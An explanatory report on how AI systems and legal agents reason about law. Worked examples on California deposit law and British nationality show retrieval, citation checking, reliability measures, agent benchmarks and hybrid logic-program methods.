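# Legal reasoning by autonomous AI systems: testing its reliability and assigning responsibility for its errors

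## What a legal answer has to get right

Legal reasoning means deciding what the law requires on a particular set of facts and giving reasons that other people can check. Lawyers do it when they advise a client or draft a contract, and judges do it when they rule on a dispute. Large language models, programs trained on large collections of text to produce text, have taken over a growing part of this work since ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Newer systems search for law, read a client's files and produce a memo, a marked-up contract or a draft court filing with little direction from a person, and some prepare or make decisions in disputes. Whether anyone can rely on the result, and who is responsible for its mistakes, depends first on what counts as a mistake in law.

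### Authority and how it lapses

A legal argument rests on authority, meaning a statute, a regulation, a court decision or another source that a court accepts as a reason. These sources are ranked, so a constitution prevails over an ordinary statute, and a statute prevails over the regulations an agency issues under it. In common law countries such as the United States and England, a lower court must also follow earlier decisions of the courts above it, which are binding authority. A decision from another state or a lower-ranking court is only persuasive, so the judge may adopt its reasoning or leave it. How strictly courts follow precedent varies from country to country. In continental European systems, no single precedent is formally binding, but a consistent line of rulings from the higher courts carries great weight. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna,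 2025) lists what a system would have to know about each country, including whether the highest court may depart from its own past rulings.

The binding part of a decision is its holding, the rule that the court needed to reach its result. The rest is commentary, which lawyers call obiter dicta. In *Granberry v. Islay Investments* (1995), a dispute over rental deposits, the California Supreme Court held that a landlord who in good faith misses the deadline for returning a deposit may still claim in court for unpaid rent, repairs and cleaning. The majority also advised lawmakers to think carefully before they write rigid rules, but the result arguably did not depend on that advice. Judges do not label the two kinds of statement, so a reader has to work out the holding from the facts and the outcome. The holding governs a later case only if the facts match in legally relevant ways. A court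 that finds a material difference "distinguishes" the precedent and need not follow it. Linna and Linna count this comparison among the hardest tasks for AI, because it depends on a principle that connects two cases, while search software mostly ranks texts by similarity of meaning.

A rule can also stop being "good law", the legal term for authority that still holds. Legislatures amend and repeal statutes, higher courts reverse decisions on appeal, and later courts overrule them in other cases. The old text often stays online. A University of San Diego page on renting gives California's maximum deposit as two months' rent for an unfurnished home and three for a furnished one, but the general limit for deposits collected since July 2024 is one month. The California Court of Appeal's opinion in *Granberry v. Islay Investments* is also online. The state Supreme Court agreed with it about the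 landlord's claims but reversed it on how to compensate the tenants as a group and on a cap on their lawyers' fees, so a citation to that opinion could be sound on the first point but not on the other two.

Nor is the newest text always the right one, since courts generally apply the law that was in force when the events took place.

### One deposit, four steps

Law schools teach a four-step pattern for legal analysis called IRAC: issue, rule, application, conclusion. Linna and Linna organise their account around it but warn that real legal argument is far more complicated and that the pattern has no separate step for the facts. It is still useful for seeing where an answer goes wrong.

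Suppose a tenant in California moved in during 2023, paid a deposit of $2,400 and left on March 1, 2026. The landlord kept the whole deposit. On April 10 the landlord emailed to say the money went to repainting and a new carpet, but attached no receipts. The tenant asks an AI system whether a landlord can charge for paint that has only faded.

The governing statute is section 1950.5 of the state's Civil Code, and the legislation tracker GovBuddy gives the text as amended in October 2025 on its page *AB 414*. A landlord has 21 days after the tenant leaves to send an itemised statement and return what remains of the deposit. In this case, the deadline was March 22. A system that answers only the question asked will correctly explain that landlords may not charge for ordinary wear and tear, but it won't mention that the landlord missed the deadline.

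Next, the system has to find the rule for a late landlord, which requires both the statute and the case. Under *Granberry*, a landlord who misses the deadline must return the entire deposit, but one who acted in good faith may still prove actual losses in court, including as a set-off (a deduction from what the landlord owes the tenant). A landlord who in bad faith fails to comply may claim nothing from the deposit, and a court may add damages of up to twice its amount. The *Granberry* opinion quotes an earlier version of the statute, which capped those extra damages at $600. An answer could easily repeat that figure, quoting a real and binding case accurately but understating the maximum extra damages for this tenant by $4,200.

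Application means fitting the rule to the facts of the case. The landlord was 19 days late, but whether that was bad faith depends on what the landlord knew and intended. In *Granberry*, the landlord had treated about $1 million from some 10,000 tenants as rent and kept it without any accounting, and the jury still found no bad faith. The tenant here has said nothing about the landlord's knowledge or intent, so a careful adviser would ask about them or say that the question of bad faith is open.

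The dates also determine which photographs the landlord had to take. The landlord had to photograph the flat after the tenant left, because that duty began in April 2025. Photographs from the start of the tenancy are compulsory only for tenancies that began on or after July 1, 2025, so this tenant cannot complain that there are none.

The correct conclusion is that the landlord should return $2,400 now. If the tenant has to sue, the landlord may try to set off the cost of real damage, and the tenant may ask for up to $4,800 more if the facts show bad faith. The $7,200 total is within the $12,500 that an individual can claim in small claims court, according to the California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California*. An answer could get every earlier step right and still end with "your landlord owes you $7,200". That would treat a possible maximum as a debt, even though the statute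 uses "may" and "up to".

### Questions with one answer and questions with several

For many legal questions, an answer is correct only if it agrees with the legal authority in force. For example, if that authority gives a landlord 21 days to act, an answer with any other number is wrong.

*Granberry* is an example of the other kind of question. Seven justices read the same few sentences of a statute to decide whether a landlord who had missed the deadline could still set off losses against the deposit. Four found no clear guidance in the text and declined to impose a penalty that the legislature had not written. Two thought the text was clear and reached the same result. The seventh, Justice Kennard, also thought it was clear but read it the other way, saying the legislature had in effect told landlords to "claim it or lose it". The trial judge had also ruled against the landlord. A competent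 lawyer could therefore have defended either answer before the 1995 decision. Lower courts in California must now follow that decision, but courts in other states may still adopt the dissent's reading.

When a question is still open, "correct" has to mean something looser. The answer should be one that a competent lawyer could defend, and it should acknowledge that the point is unsettled and address the best opposing argument. By that standard, a flat "no, the landlord cannot set off" would have been a poor answer in 1994 even if the court had later agreed with it. A judge, however, has to pick one reading, since courts cannot refuse to decide a case just because the law is unclear.

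Legislatures deliberately use some open-textured words, such as "reasonable", so that courts can fit the rule to the case. Linna and Linna argue that better search will not settle such words, because no reference text covers every situation. That is true of borderline cases, but hardly anyone would call paint that has faded over ten years "damage". A system that treats every open-textured word as uncertain in every case is therefore also wrong.

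The law handles doubt about facts differently, by assigning the burden of proof to one side, which loses if the evidence falls short. A court can therefore decide the case even if nobody can show whether the carpet was already stained in 2023. The deposit statute puts the burden on the landlord to prove that the amounts claimed are reasonable. An AI system would be wrong to guess which story is likelier on thin evidence when the right finding is "not proved".

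### Four demands on an answer

An answer can meet one of the following demands and fail another, so a test has to check them separately.

The conclusion has to be right, or defensible where the question is open. The authority cited has to be real and current, and it has to support the statement it is cited for. A fabricated authority is a case, statute or quotation that does not exist. A misgrounded citation points to a real source that does not support the claim. The reasoning also has to be valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the rule and the facts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, stress that a model can reach a legally correct result through flawed steps. For example, a model might tell the tenant: "Your landlord must return the deposit, because *Granberry* held that late landlords lose all their claims." The instruction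 is right, but the reason given is nearly the opposite of the holding, and the tenant would go to court unprepared for the set-off. Hu and colleagues add a separate test of trustworthiness, which covers matters such as bias against a group of litigants.

Completeness is the easiest requirement to overlook, because nothing on the page looks wrong when something is missing. The tenant whose answer left out the deadline received only true statements. Professional legal work has many more points that an answer can omit. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) reported that the Legal Agent Benchmark, a public set of test tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, has more than 1,200 tasks and over 75,000 criteria written by experts. That is an average of roughly 60 criteria per task.

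### Agents and degrees of autonomy

A legal agent is a language model that works through a legal task in many steps, using tools such as search and file editing, until it submits a finished product. *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a benchmark in which the agent receives an instruction and a client's documents and has to produce a work product for review. The model runs in a harness, the software that calls the model, gives it tools, runs its steps and collects its output. The same model can perform differently in a different harness.

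An agent's autonomy is separate from its capability. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Developers can therefore make a very capable agent ask permission at every step, or let a weak one run unattended. Their scale has five levels, each named for the user's role.

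| User's role | Who does what | In the deposit dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs every action | The tenant asks for the deadline and does the rest |
| Collaborator | User and agent plan and work together | A lawyer writes the demand letter while the agent checks the deductions |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for information and preferences | The agent drafts the claim and asks when the landlord last painted |
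| Approver | The agent stops only at specified risky steps | The agent prepares everything and waits for approval to file |
| Observer | The user can only monitor | The agent files the claim and settles it |

For legal work, three broader degrees of autonomy are usually enough: answering a question, drafting for review, and acting or deciding without review. *Mind The Gap* (2026) objects to scales of this kind because they put a chatbot and a system that acts through other software on one line, as if the two differed only in how much a person is involved, when they differ in structure. The objection is persuasive mainly at the step from drafting to acting without review. An error in a draft takes a reviewer some time to correct, but an error in a filed claim or a signed settlement changes somebody's rights before anyone has looked. The differences before that step are matters of degree, and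 the scale describes them well enough.

Lawyers and regulators often want a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve the output before it takes effect. This also affects accountability. In this report, an AI system counts as accountable only if an identifiable person or body must explain its errors, and a court or regulator can sanction them and order them to repair the harm. A lawyer who signs a filing is such a person. When an AI agent advises a tenant directly, it may be much harder to identify an accountable person or body.

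### Average scores and reliability

Reliability is how consistently a system gives correct and complete answers under the conditions in which people use it. An average score is a poor guide to reliability. If a document has 60 points to get right and an agent has a 99% chance on each, independently of the others, it gets all 60 right only about 55% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure will differ, but an agent that scores 99% on individual points can still make an error in nearly half its documents. An average also counts a misnumbered paragraph as heavily as a missed deadline, unless the scorer weights the points by importance.

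Average accuracy also doesn't show whether a system's failures are predictable. Two systems might each answer 90% of deposit questions correctly. The first always fails on the same tenth of the questions, say those about tenants in the armed forces, for whom the statute has special rules. The second has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any question. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such systems by running each task several times, taking the share of successful runs *p*, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. The first system scores 1 and the second 0.64. Consistency isn't good in itself, since the first system is consistently wrong about tenants in the armed forces, but a law firm can discover that and send those cases to a lawyer. With the second system, it would have to check every answer.

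Rabanser and colleagues also look at whether an agent still performs well when a request is reworded, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm its failures do. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant and customer service tasks, and found that reliability had improved only a little while accuracy had risen quickly. None of the tasks was legal, and stronger models have come out since. Their advice to require more reliability from agents with more autonomy depends less on particular models. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful to a lawyer who checks its drafts, but unacceptable if it files them itself.

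## How an AI agent carries out a legal task

A language model only produces text, so a program called the harness turns some of that text into actions. At each turn, the harness sends the model the instruction, a list of available tools and a record of the work so far. The model responds with a request, for example to open a lease or to search for cases on late deposits. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the model submits a document or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

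Suppose the California tenant whose landlord kept a $2,400 deposit goes to a legal aid clinic. A lawyer there gives an agent a folder and tells it to draft a letter demanding the deposit back. The folder contains the lease, the tenant's written notice, a bank record of the payment, the emails between the tenant and the landlord, and forty photographs of the flat.

### Reading the file and planning the work

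The agent starts by opening the documents and noting names, dates and sums of money. Later steps usually work from these notes, so an early mistake spreads. If the notice gives February 28 as the leaving date but an email shows the tenant handed over the keys on March 1, an agent that reads only the notice will set the landlord's deadline a day early and repeat the error in the letter.

A folder this small fits into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The files for a company merger may be too large, so the agent has to search them or work from summaries, which can omit an important clause. Models also tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input. In their survey *LLM Agents in Law*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to equip agents with a separate memory for facts and intermediate results. An agent with access to a law firm's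 whole document system could also breach the "ethical walls" that keep lawyers on one matter away from another client's confidential files.

The agent makes a plan from the instruction and the notes. A good plan here would be to work out the deadline, find the current statute, find out what a late landlord may still claim, check whether the April 10 email counts as an itemised statement, and then write the letter. If the plan skips the deadline, even a well-written letter will discuss the carpets without addressing whether the landlord was late. The agent also has to change the plan when the research turns up something new. Once it learns that extra damages depend on bad faith, it should look for evidence of what the landlord knew, or ask the lawyer.

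### How a search finds and ranks passages

The agent now needs law that is not in the folder. What the model learned in training may be out of date, and nobody can trace it to a source. Most legal AI systems therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they fetch texts from a database and give them to the model before it answers.

One such database is CourtListener, a free collection of US court records from the nonprofit Free Law Project. *CourtListener is now available inside Claude* (O'Diah, 2026) announced in May that AI agents could connect to it directly. According to Free Law Project's *Using the CourtListener MCP in Claude, ChatGPT, and Other AI Assistants*, an agent can search it by keyword or by meaning, and can look up which cases an opinion cites and which later cases cite it.

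Keyword search ranks passages higher when they contain the words of the query, and it gives rare words more weight. A common weight is the logarithm of the ratio of total documents to documents that contain the word. In a collection of a million opinions, if "landlord" occurs in 50,000 and "setoff" in 1,000, the weights are about 1.3 and 3 (in base 10), so a match on "setoff" counts more than twice as much. Keyword search can miss relevant opinions that use different words from the query, such as when a search for "deduct repair costs" misses an opinion that uses only the word "setoff".

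Semantic search gets around this. A model converts every passage, and the query, into an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers, and its training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The system then compares the query **q** with each passage **d**, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(**q**, **d**) = (**q** · **d**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**d**‖)

A value near 1 means the two texts are close in meaning, and a value near 0 usually means they are largely unrelated. Semantic search can blur distinctions that keyword search keeps, such as the difference between section 1950.5 and section 1950.7, so many systems run both and merge the two rankings. One simple method scores each passage by adding 1/(60 + rank) from each list. A passage ranked third in both lists scores 0.0317, slightly higher than the 0.0307 for one ranked first by keyword and tenth by meaning. A slower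 model may then process each of the top few dozen passages together with the query and reorder them.

The agent receives only the top of the final list, perhaps ten passages. If the decisive case ranks eleventh, the agent will miss it unless it searches again with different wording. Liu and colleagues describe agents that rewrite the query after each attempt and keep promising results from earlier rounds. Their searches succeeded more often as a result.

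### Why a close match may not be good law

Every score above depends only on the text of the query and the passage, so it doesn't measure whether the passage is binding or current. That depends on which court wrote the passage, where the tenant would sue, whether the passage belongs to the holding, and what courts and legislatures did afterwards. If a higher court reverses an opinion, the opinion keeps its place in the ranking because its wording hasn't changed.

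*Granberry*, the leading California case on landlords who miss the deadline for returning a deposit, shows how a single search can mislead an agent. A query about whether such landlords can still claim for damage could return three opinions on that question: the state Supreme Court's majority opinion, the Court of Appeal opinion it partly reversed, and Justice Kennard's dissent. Databases usually split opinions into passages before indexing them, so the agent may receive a paragraph from the dissent under the name of a binding case, even though it states a view the majority rejected. The wording of the query can make this more likely. A search for "late landlord forfeits the deposit" looks for passages similar to that phrase, and the dissent's "claim it or lose it" is a closer match than the majority's holding.

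Labeling each passage with its court, date and type of opinion is part of the remedy, because the agent can then filter out the dissent. The labels would not show that a later case had overruled one point of a decision but not the rest. Lawyers check for that with a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions treated a case. A list of citing cases alone is not enough, because a court may cite a case to reject it.

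Finding a case and checking its status therefore require separate tools, and a database may have a search tool without a citator, which checks status. On CourtListener, semantic search is live, while the citator is a separate project that needed legal volunteers to label data, according to a list of Free Law Project posts headed by Gao's *Semantic Search Is Now on CourtListener*. The commercial database Westlaw has long had both. According to Thomson Reuters' *Legal research meets generative AI*, the language model in Westlaw relies heavily on material that lawyer-editors have added to the law: summaries of each point in a case, a subject classification and the citator KeyCite. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it is plausible because the editors supply information that the text of an opinion lacks.

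Statutes require a different check because the agent may need the version in force on a past date. Liu and colleagues describe designs that check the relevant place and date before answering, and one that builds research out of small, fixed operations such as "fetch this section as it stood on this day". A reviewer can repeat those operations and get the same text. In the tenant's case, that text would show which photographs the landlord had to take.

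When the agent has found an authority, it should open the full text and store the citation, the court, the date, the exact words and the point they support. If it keeps only a paraphrase, the qualifications tend to disappear. For example, "A landlord who acted in good faith may still prove losses in court" turns into "landlords may deduct losses", and the agent then concedes more in the letter than the law requires.

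### Astra for Law

When OpenAI launched Astra for Law on September 17, 2026, it published a comparison that helps show how much a specialised legal search adds. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes the product as GPT-6 Astra, then the company's most powerful model, combined with settings, tools and context for legal work. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*, stresses that the product is not a new model. OpenAI added instructions for legal analysis and a search index of more than 230 million web addresses, covering US case law (supplied by CourtListener), statutes, regulations, court rules and administrative decisions. Taylor (2026), in *OpenAI introduces law-specific AI tool, Astra for Law*, adds that OpenAI updates the index daily and at first offered the product only in the United States.

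Riley reports that in OpenAI's own test, Astra for Law answered 54% of 200 legal research questions correctly, compared with 38.7% for GPT-6 Astra with ordinary web search. Both ran at their highest reasoning effort. The questions came from the private validation set of Legal Research Bench, a benchmark from the testing company Vals AI. With 200 questions, the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

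Both systems in the comparison used the same underlying model, so the improvement came from what OpenAI built around it. The comparison does not separate the effect of the index from that of the instructions, and better instructions might account for part of the gain. OpenAI's other two figures measure search more directly. Astra for Law found 24% more of the reference cases on questions that depended on case law. On another set of questions, which OpenAI describes as audited, it also measured how often each system found the right passage within the right opinion. The largest gain on that measure was 54%. Even with the better search, Astra for Law got 92 of the 200 questions wrong. Some of those errors must have come from how it chose among authorities or applied them, which no index could fix.

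The September figures describe an earlier version. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) announced an update on November 17. From then on, any ChatGPT Enterprise customer could request access, which had been limited to selected firms.

### Drafting, checking and revising

To write the letter, the agent combines its notes, the stored authorities and the lawyer's instruction. Firms often add their own material. According to Riley, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell has a tool that uses its negotiating playbooks and selected past agreements to review a new deal and propose changes to the text. In OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Harvey describes a panel that stores lawyers' preferences, such as numbered lists or a favoured source, and shows them beside the source material and the draft. Harvey credits the model with better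 formatting and more complete documents, though good formatting also makes a weak draft harder to spot. The piece is a customer story and includes no measurements.

Drafting errors often come from combining correct pieces incorrectly. For example, the agent might demand the deposit and the possible extra damages as one fixed debt. It may also write a persuasive sentence first and look for a citation afterwards, which can easily lead to a misgrounded citation.

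The agent checks the draft against the instruction and the sources, and produces a list of faults. Some checks are mechanical, such as using a line of code to confirm that 21 days after March 1 is March 22. Anthropic's *CourtListener* page lists a function that extracts the citations from a text and looks them up in a database, which catches cases that do not exist. A real case cited for the wrong point passes that test. To catch that error, the agent has to reopen *Granberry* and compare it with the sentence in the letter, and if the model misread the case the first time, it may well misread it again. Omissions are harder still to catch, because the agent has to compare the draft with what a good letter would contain.

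Revising the letter can introduce new errors. An agent that corrects the deadline in the second paragraph may leave the old date in the fifth, so the revised letter needs another check. The lawyer should also get a note of what remains unresolved, in this case whether the landlord acted in bad faith.

### Harvey's study of agents at work

A harness can save a trace, the full sequence of an agent's actions. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra used traces to study which working habits were associated with success on Harvey's test tasks (*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, May 26, 2026). Their agents could take six actions: read a document, search the client's files, execute code, write, validate a draft against the instruction or the record, and edit it after validation. Search covered only the client's files, so the study provides no evidence about how agents find law.

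Most agents read first, then ran some analysis and wrote a draft. In a smaller share of runs, the agent went back to check and revise. Grupen and colleagues measured success by the all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which a document satisfies every criterion.

| Behaviour | Difference in all-pass rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Revising the document after a check | +1.5 |
| Checking the draft after writing it | +0.8 |
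| Reading widely before drafting, for example over 90% of the documents | +0.4 |
| Searching the client's files for particular facts | +0.3 |
| Using code to calculate, extract or verify | +0.3 |
| Returning to the source documents after drafting | +0.3 |
| Making five or more tool calls in one turn | −0.5 |
| Drafting without any later check or revision | −1.2 |

The pass rates behind these differences are very low. The best model of the time, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1% of the tasks, and the weakest of the five that Grupen and colleagues name passed 0.8%. A gain of 1.5 percentage points means 15 more fully correct documents in every 1,000. For a model that passes 4%, that is a large relative improvement, but more than nine in ten documents would still fail. The rows also cannot be added together, because a run that revises after a check has also made the check.

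Grupen and colleagues sometimes write as if the behaviours caused the improvement, but their figures are correlations. The models differed in both habits and ability. Opus 4.7 scored highest and also checked and revised its work most visibly. If the averages pool runs from several models, as the description suggests, part of the difference may reflect which model did the work.

A made-up example shows how large that effect can be. Suppose one model passes 7% of tasks and revises in 60% of its runs, while another passes 2% and revises in 30%. Both do the same number of tasks, and revising makes no difference to either model's results. The pooled pass rate is then 5.3% for runs with revision and 3.8% for runs without, a gap of 1.5 points that revising did not cause. Easy tasks could have a similar effect if they leave an agent more time to revise.

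The smaller differences may also be due to chance. With pass rates around 4%, distinguishing a 1.5-point gap from noise at the usual 5% significance level takes about 1,300 independent runs in each group, and a 0.3-point gap takes more than 30,000.

Revision still plausibly helps, since a draft with a fault cannot pass until something removes the fault. Running one model on the same tasks with and without the revision step would test this and show whether the step is worth its price. Opus 4.7 took about 22 minutes and cost $50.90 per task, roughly three times the cost of GPT-5.5, which searched the files more and did better on research-heavy work.

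### Dividing the work among several agents

Some systems divide the work described so far among several agents, often the same model with different instructions. Liu and colleagues describe two such systems, MALR and ChatLaw, in which separate agents extract legal rules, analyse facts and produce the final synthesis. In another system, specialised agents take turns examining the facts and refining a legal argument. The resulting argument stayed closer to the facts than one produced by a single agent.

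The main advantage of a separate checker is that it has not seen how the drafter reached its conclusion, so it has less reason to repeat it. If a drafter gets 10 points in 100 wrong and a checker catches 80% of the errors, two remain. That calculation assumes that the checker and the drafter tend to make different mistakes. Two copies of one model are likely to make many of the same ones, and if both read the dissent in *Granberry* as the holding, the checker will approve the error.

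Agreement among agents is weak evidence for the same reason. Liu and colleagues mention a simulation of civil mediation in which the agents showed group polarisation and reached only a superficial consensus. They also cite a judgment-prediction system that scores the reliability of each contribution, because uncontrolled debate between agents gave unstable results.

Passing work between agents creates its own errors. If the agent that analyses the facts reports that "the landlord replied in April and returned nothing", the report is true but leaves out March 1. The agent that writes the letter then cannot tell that the landlord was late unless it goes back to the folder.

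## Writing law as logic so that conclusions can be checked

A second language model is a weak check on the first if both tend to misread the same case. A conclusion can instead be checked by writing the legal rules and the facts in a formal language and running a solver, a program that applies fixed rules of inference to work out what follows. The same input always gives the same output, and a reader can trace each step. Researchers built legal reasoning programs this way decades before language models existed. In newer hybrid systems, a language model translates the rules and facts into code, which experts used to do by hand, and the solver still does the deduction.

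### A nationality rule as a program

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translates a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The researchers chose this statute partly because no court decisions complicated it when they began in 1983.

Section 1(1) covers people born in the United Kingdom on or after January 1, 1983, when the Act took effect. Such a person is a British citizen if, at the time of birth, either parent was a British citizen or "settled" in the country. A simplified encoding looks like this:

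```
citizen(C)       if  born_in_UK(C, D)  and  D is 1 Jan 1983 or later
                 and parent(P, C)      and  qualifies(P, D)
qualifies(P, D)  if  citizen_on(P, D)
qualifies(P, D)  if  settled_on(P, D)
parent(P, C)     if  mother(P, C)
parent(P, C)     if  father(P, C)
```

Suppose Maya was born in Leeds on May 4, 1990. Her father, Tom, was a British citizen, her mother, Ana, was Brazilian, and the two never married. The solver checks whether Maya is a citizen by working backwards from that conclusion. It confirms the place and date of birth, looks for a qualifying parent, finds Tom and returns "yes".

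The deduction is valid, but the answer is wrong because in 1990 section 50(9) counted a man as the father only of his legitimate children. Sergot and colleagues met this problem because they encoded the Act section by section and repeatedly had to rewrite earlier rules when they reached later sections. Under section 47, for instance, a child becomes legitimate if the parents marry after the birth. They therefore had to redefine "parent" as a relationship that holds on a particular date, which affected every rule that used the word.

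Once the rule about fathers is right, Maya's citizenship depends on Ana. The Act defines "settled" as ordinarily resident in the United Kingdom, with no limit under immigration law on how long the person may stay. Ana had permission to stay indefinitely, which a document can prove. But she had spent the previous year working in Lisbon, returning to her flat in Leeds for one week a month. In the *Shah* case, reported in 1983, the House of Lords took "ordinarily resident" to mean living somewhere voluntarily and for a settled purpose, as part of the regular order of one's life. A programmer could add that definition as another rule, but someone would still have to decide whether Ana's life fitted it.

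When a condition contains a vague term, Sergot and colleagues let the program assume that the condition holds and include that assumption in its answer. For example, the program might conclude that Maya is a citizen if Ana was ordinarily resident in the United Kingdom on May 4, 1990. The program doesn't settle whether Ana was ordinarily resident, but a lawyer can see from the answer exactly what to investigate.

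Missing facts cause another difficulty. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, explains that in Prolog "not X" means the solver failed to prove X, so anything unknown counts as false. That suits section 1(2), which presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the country has a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. But in Maya's case, if nobody enters anything about Ana's residence, a program that doesn't prompt for it will return "not a citizen" when the right answer is "unknown".

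### Arguing from earlier cases

Lawyers usually argue about a phrase like "ordinarily resident" by comparing the facts with those of decided cases. HYPO, a program that Kevin Ashley developed in the 1980s, did this for disputes over trade secrets. It described each case by its factors, meaning patterns of fact that favour one side. (Ashley called them dimensions, because some vary in degree, such as how many outsiders had learned the secret.)

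Suppose a company sues a rival for stealing a design. Two factors favour the company: its staff had signed confidentiality agreements, and the rival had paid a former engineer for the design. The company had also shown the design to customers, a factor that favours the rival. In precedent A, a company with the same two favourable factors won. In precedent B, a company that had shown its design to customers and had no confidentiality agreements lost.

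The company draws an analogy with A. The rival distinguishes A, because nobody in that case had shown the design to outsiders, and cites B. The company then distinguishes B by pointing to its own confidentiality agreements. HYPO generated arguments in this three-step form. It treated one precedent as more on point than another if the first shared with the new case every factor that the second did, and at least one more. Here A shares the agreements and the payment, while B shares only the disclosure to customers. Neither set of shared factors contains the other, so neither precedent is more on point and each side can still rely on its own.

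People using HYPO made the decision themselves and had to describe every case in its terms by hand. Language models can now suggest which factors apply to a case, but a wrong suggestion, such as an agreement that nobody signed, would change which precedents look closest.

### Catala and the structure of statutes

Statutes tend to state a general rule and then add exceptions, sometimes many pages later. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), Catala, a programming language for legislation by Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, is based on this observation. California, for example, limits rental deposits to one month's rent but lets some small landlords take two months' rent, except from members of the armed forces. In most programming languages, a programmer would merge these provisions into one nested condition, but Catala lets the programmer write the code for each provision separately, beside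 its legal text, and mark which provisions are exceptions to others. A lawyer can then compare text and code line by line, and an amendment usually affects only one piece of code. If two exceptions apply at once and neither has priority, the program reports a conflict.

Writing a law this way can expose errors in software that agencies already use. *Closing the Loop* reports that a Catala version of the French family benefits rules revealed a bug in the benefit agency's own program. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, gives a different account of the same test, in which the Catala version matched the official simulator and OpenFisca, another system for encoding tax and benefit law, was missing a rule.

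### Combining a language model with a solver

Most experiments with hybrids use SARA, a dataset built on nine sections of the US federal tax code, which were edited to remove ambiguity. It includes 376 short cases written for the dataset, of which 276 require a yes-or-no answer and 100 require an amount of tax. It also includes a hand-written Prolog translation of every section and case.

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) uses the 100 cases whose answer is an amount to compare a model's direct answers with two hybrid methods. In the first, the model translated both the statute and the facts into Prolog. In the second, it received the experts' Prolog version of the statute and five similar worked cases, and translated only the facts. The system abstained if the program failed to run or took longer than ten seconds.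 In some runs, it also abstained unless two separate attempts gave the same amount.

| Method (GPT-5, August 2025) | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| Model encodes statute and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| Experts' statute, model encodes facts | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| As above, and two attempts must agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |

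The cost column shows the estimated cost of errors and abstentions to a company that took responsibility for them. Jurayj and colleagues charged the full amount of any overpayment, a 20% penalty on large underpayments, nothing for small underpayments, and $270 for each abstention, the average cost of filing a US tax return. Abstentions account for $13.50 of the $15.78. That figure excludes the work of encoding the statute. A few large errors dominate the averages, so the estimate for direct answers has a margin of $288 either way.

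Program failures were a poor warning of wrong answers. When GPT-5 encoded everything itself, the system abstained on 34 cases, yet 13 of its 66 answers (20%) were still wrong, compared with 24% of the direct answers. Checking for agreement between methods worked better. The older GPT-4.1 gave the same amount directly and through the experts' encoding of the statute in 47 cases, and all 47 were correct. With so few cases, the true error rate could still be about 6%. A person would also have to handle the other 53 cases.

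*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and the experts' Prolog version of the statute. GPT-5.2 calculated the right tax in 73% of cases when it answered directly and in 87.5% when it used Prolog. On the yes-or-no questions, direct answers did better, at 90% against 86%. The researchers then changed numbers in the statute and the cases so that a model could not rely on remembered answers. On yes-or-no questions that required arithmetic, GPT-5's direct score fell from 98% to 73%, while its score with Prolog stayed at 95%.

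That contrast probably overstates the hybrid's advantage. Some of the altered questions gave an amount only 1 to 5% away from the correct one, which may have made them harder. Kordjamshidi and colleagues also produced the new answers by running the experts' Prolog rules, which the hybrid used too. If those rules misstate the statute anywhere, the hybrid's matching errors would be scored as correct.

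### When the model has to encode the law itself

Most laws have no expert encoding. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), a set of 6,232 tasks on taxes, airline baggage fees, housing law and immigration appeals, requires the model to encode the rules as well as the facts. On 35 tax cases that the researchers picked for difficulty, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 44%. Most failures were programs that ran but gave a wrong answer. In the hard housing cases that three OpenAI models got wrong on every attempt, the models had used the wrong rule more than nine times out of ten. In the hard tax cases that they got wrong on every attempt, the most common error was a wrongly encoded fact, such as a person's filing status.

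Results improved sharply within six months, at least for tax forms. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn US tax forms and their instructions into a program of more than 10,000 lines in Lean, a language that can also check mathematical proofs. Each computed box on a form became one function. The system ran the program on sample returns, compared every box with the expected value, and had the model rewrite any function that was wrong. The researchers then tested the program on returns that accountants had written separately and that the model had never seen.

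For tax year 2025, GPT-6 completed 66% of returns correctly when it worked directly with web search. Its first draft of the program got 95% right, and the repaired program got all of them right. These percentages are consistent with 50 returns for the direct method and 40 for the programs, so the two methods may not have been tested on exactly the same returns. Box-by-box repair was not always the best method, since Claude Opus 5.5 reached 85% with it and 95% with ordinary debugging.

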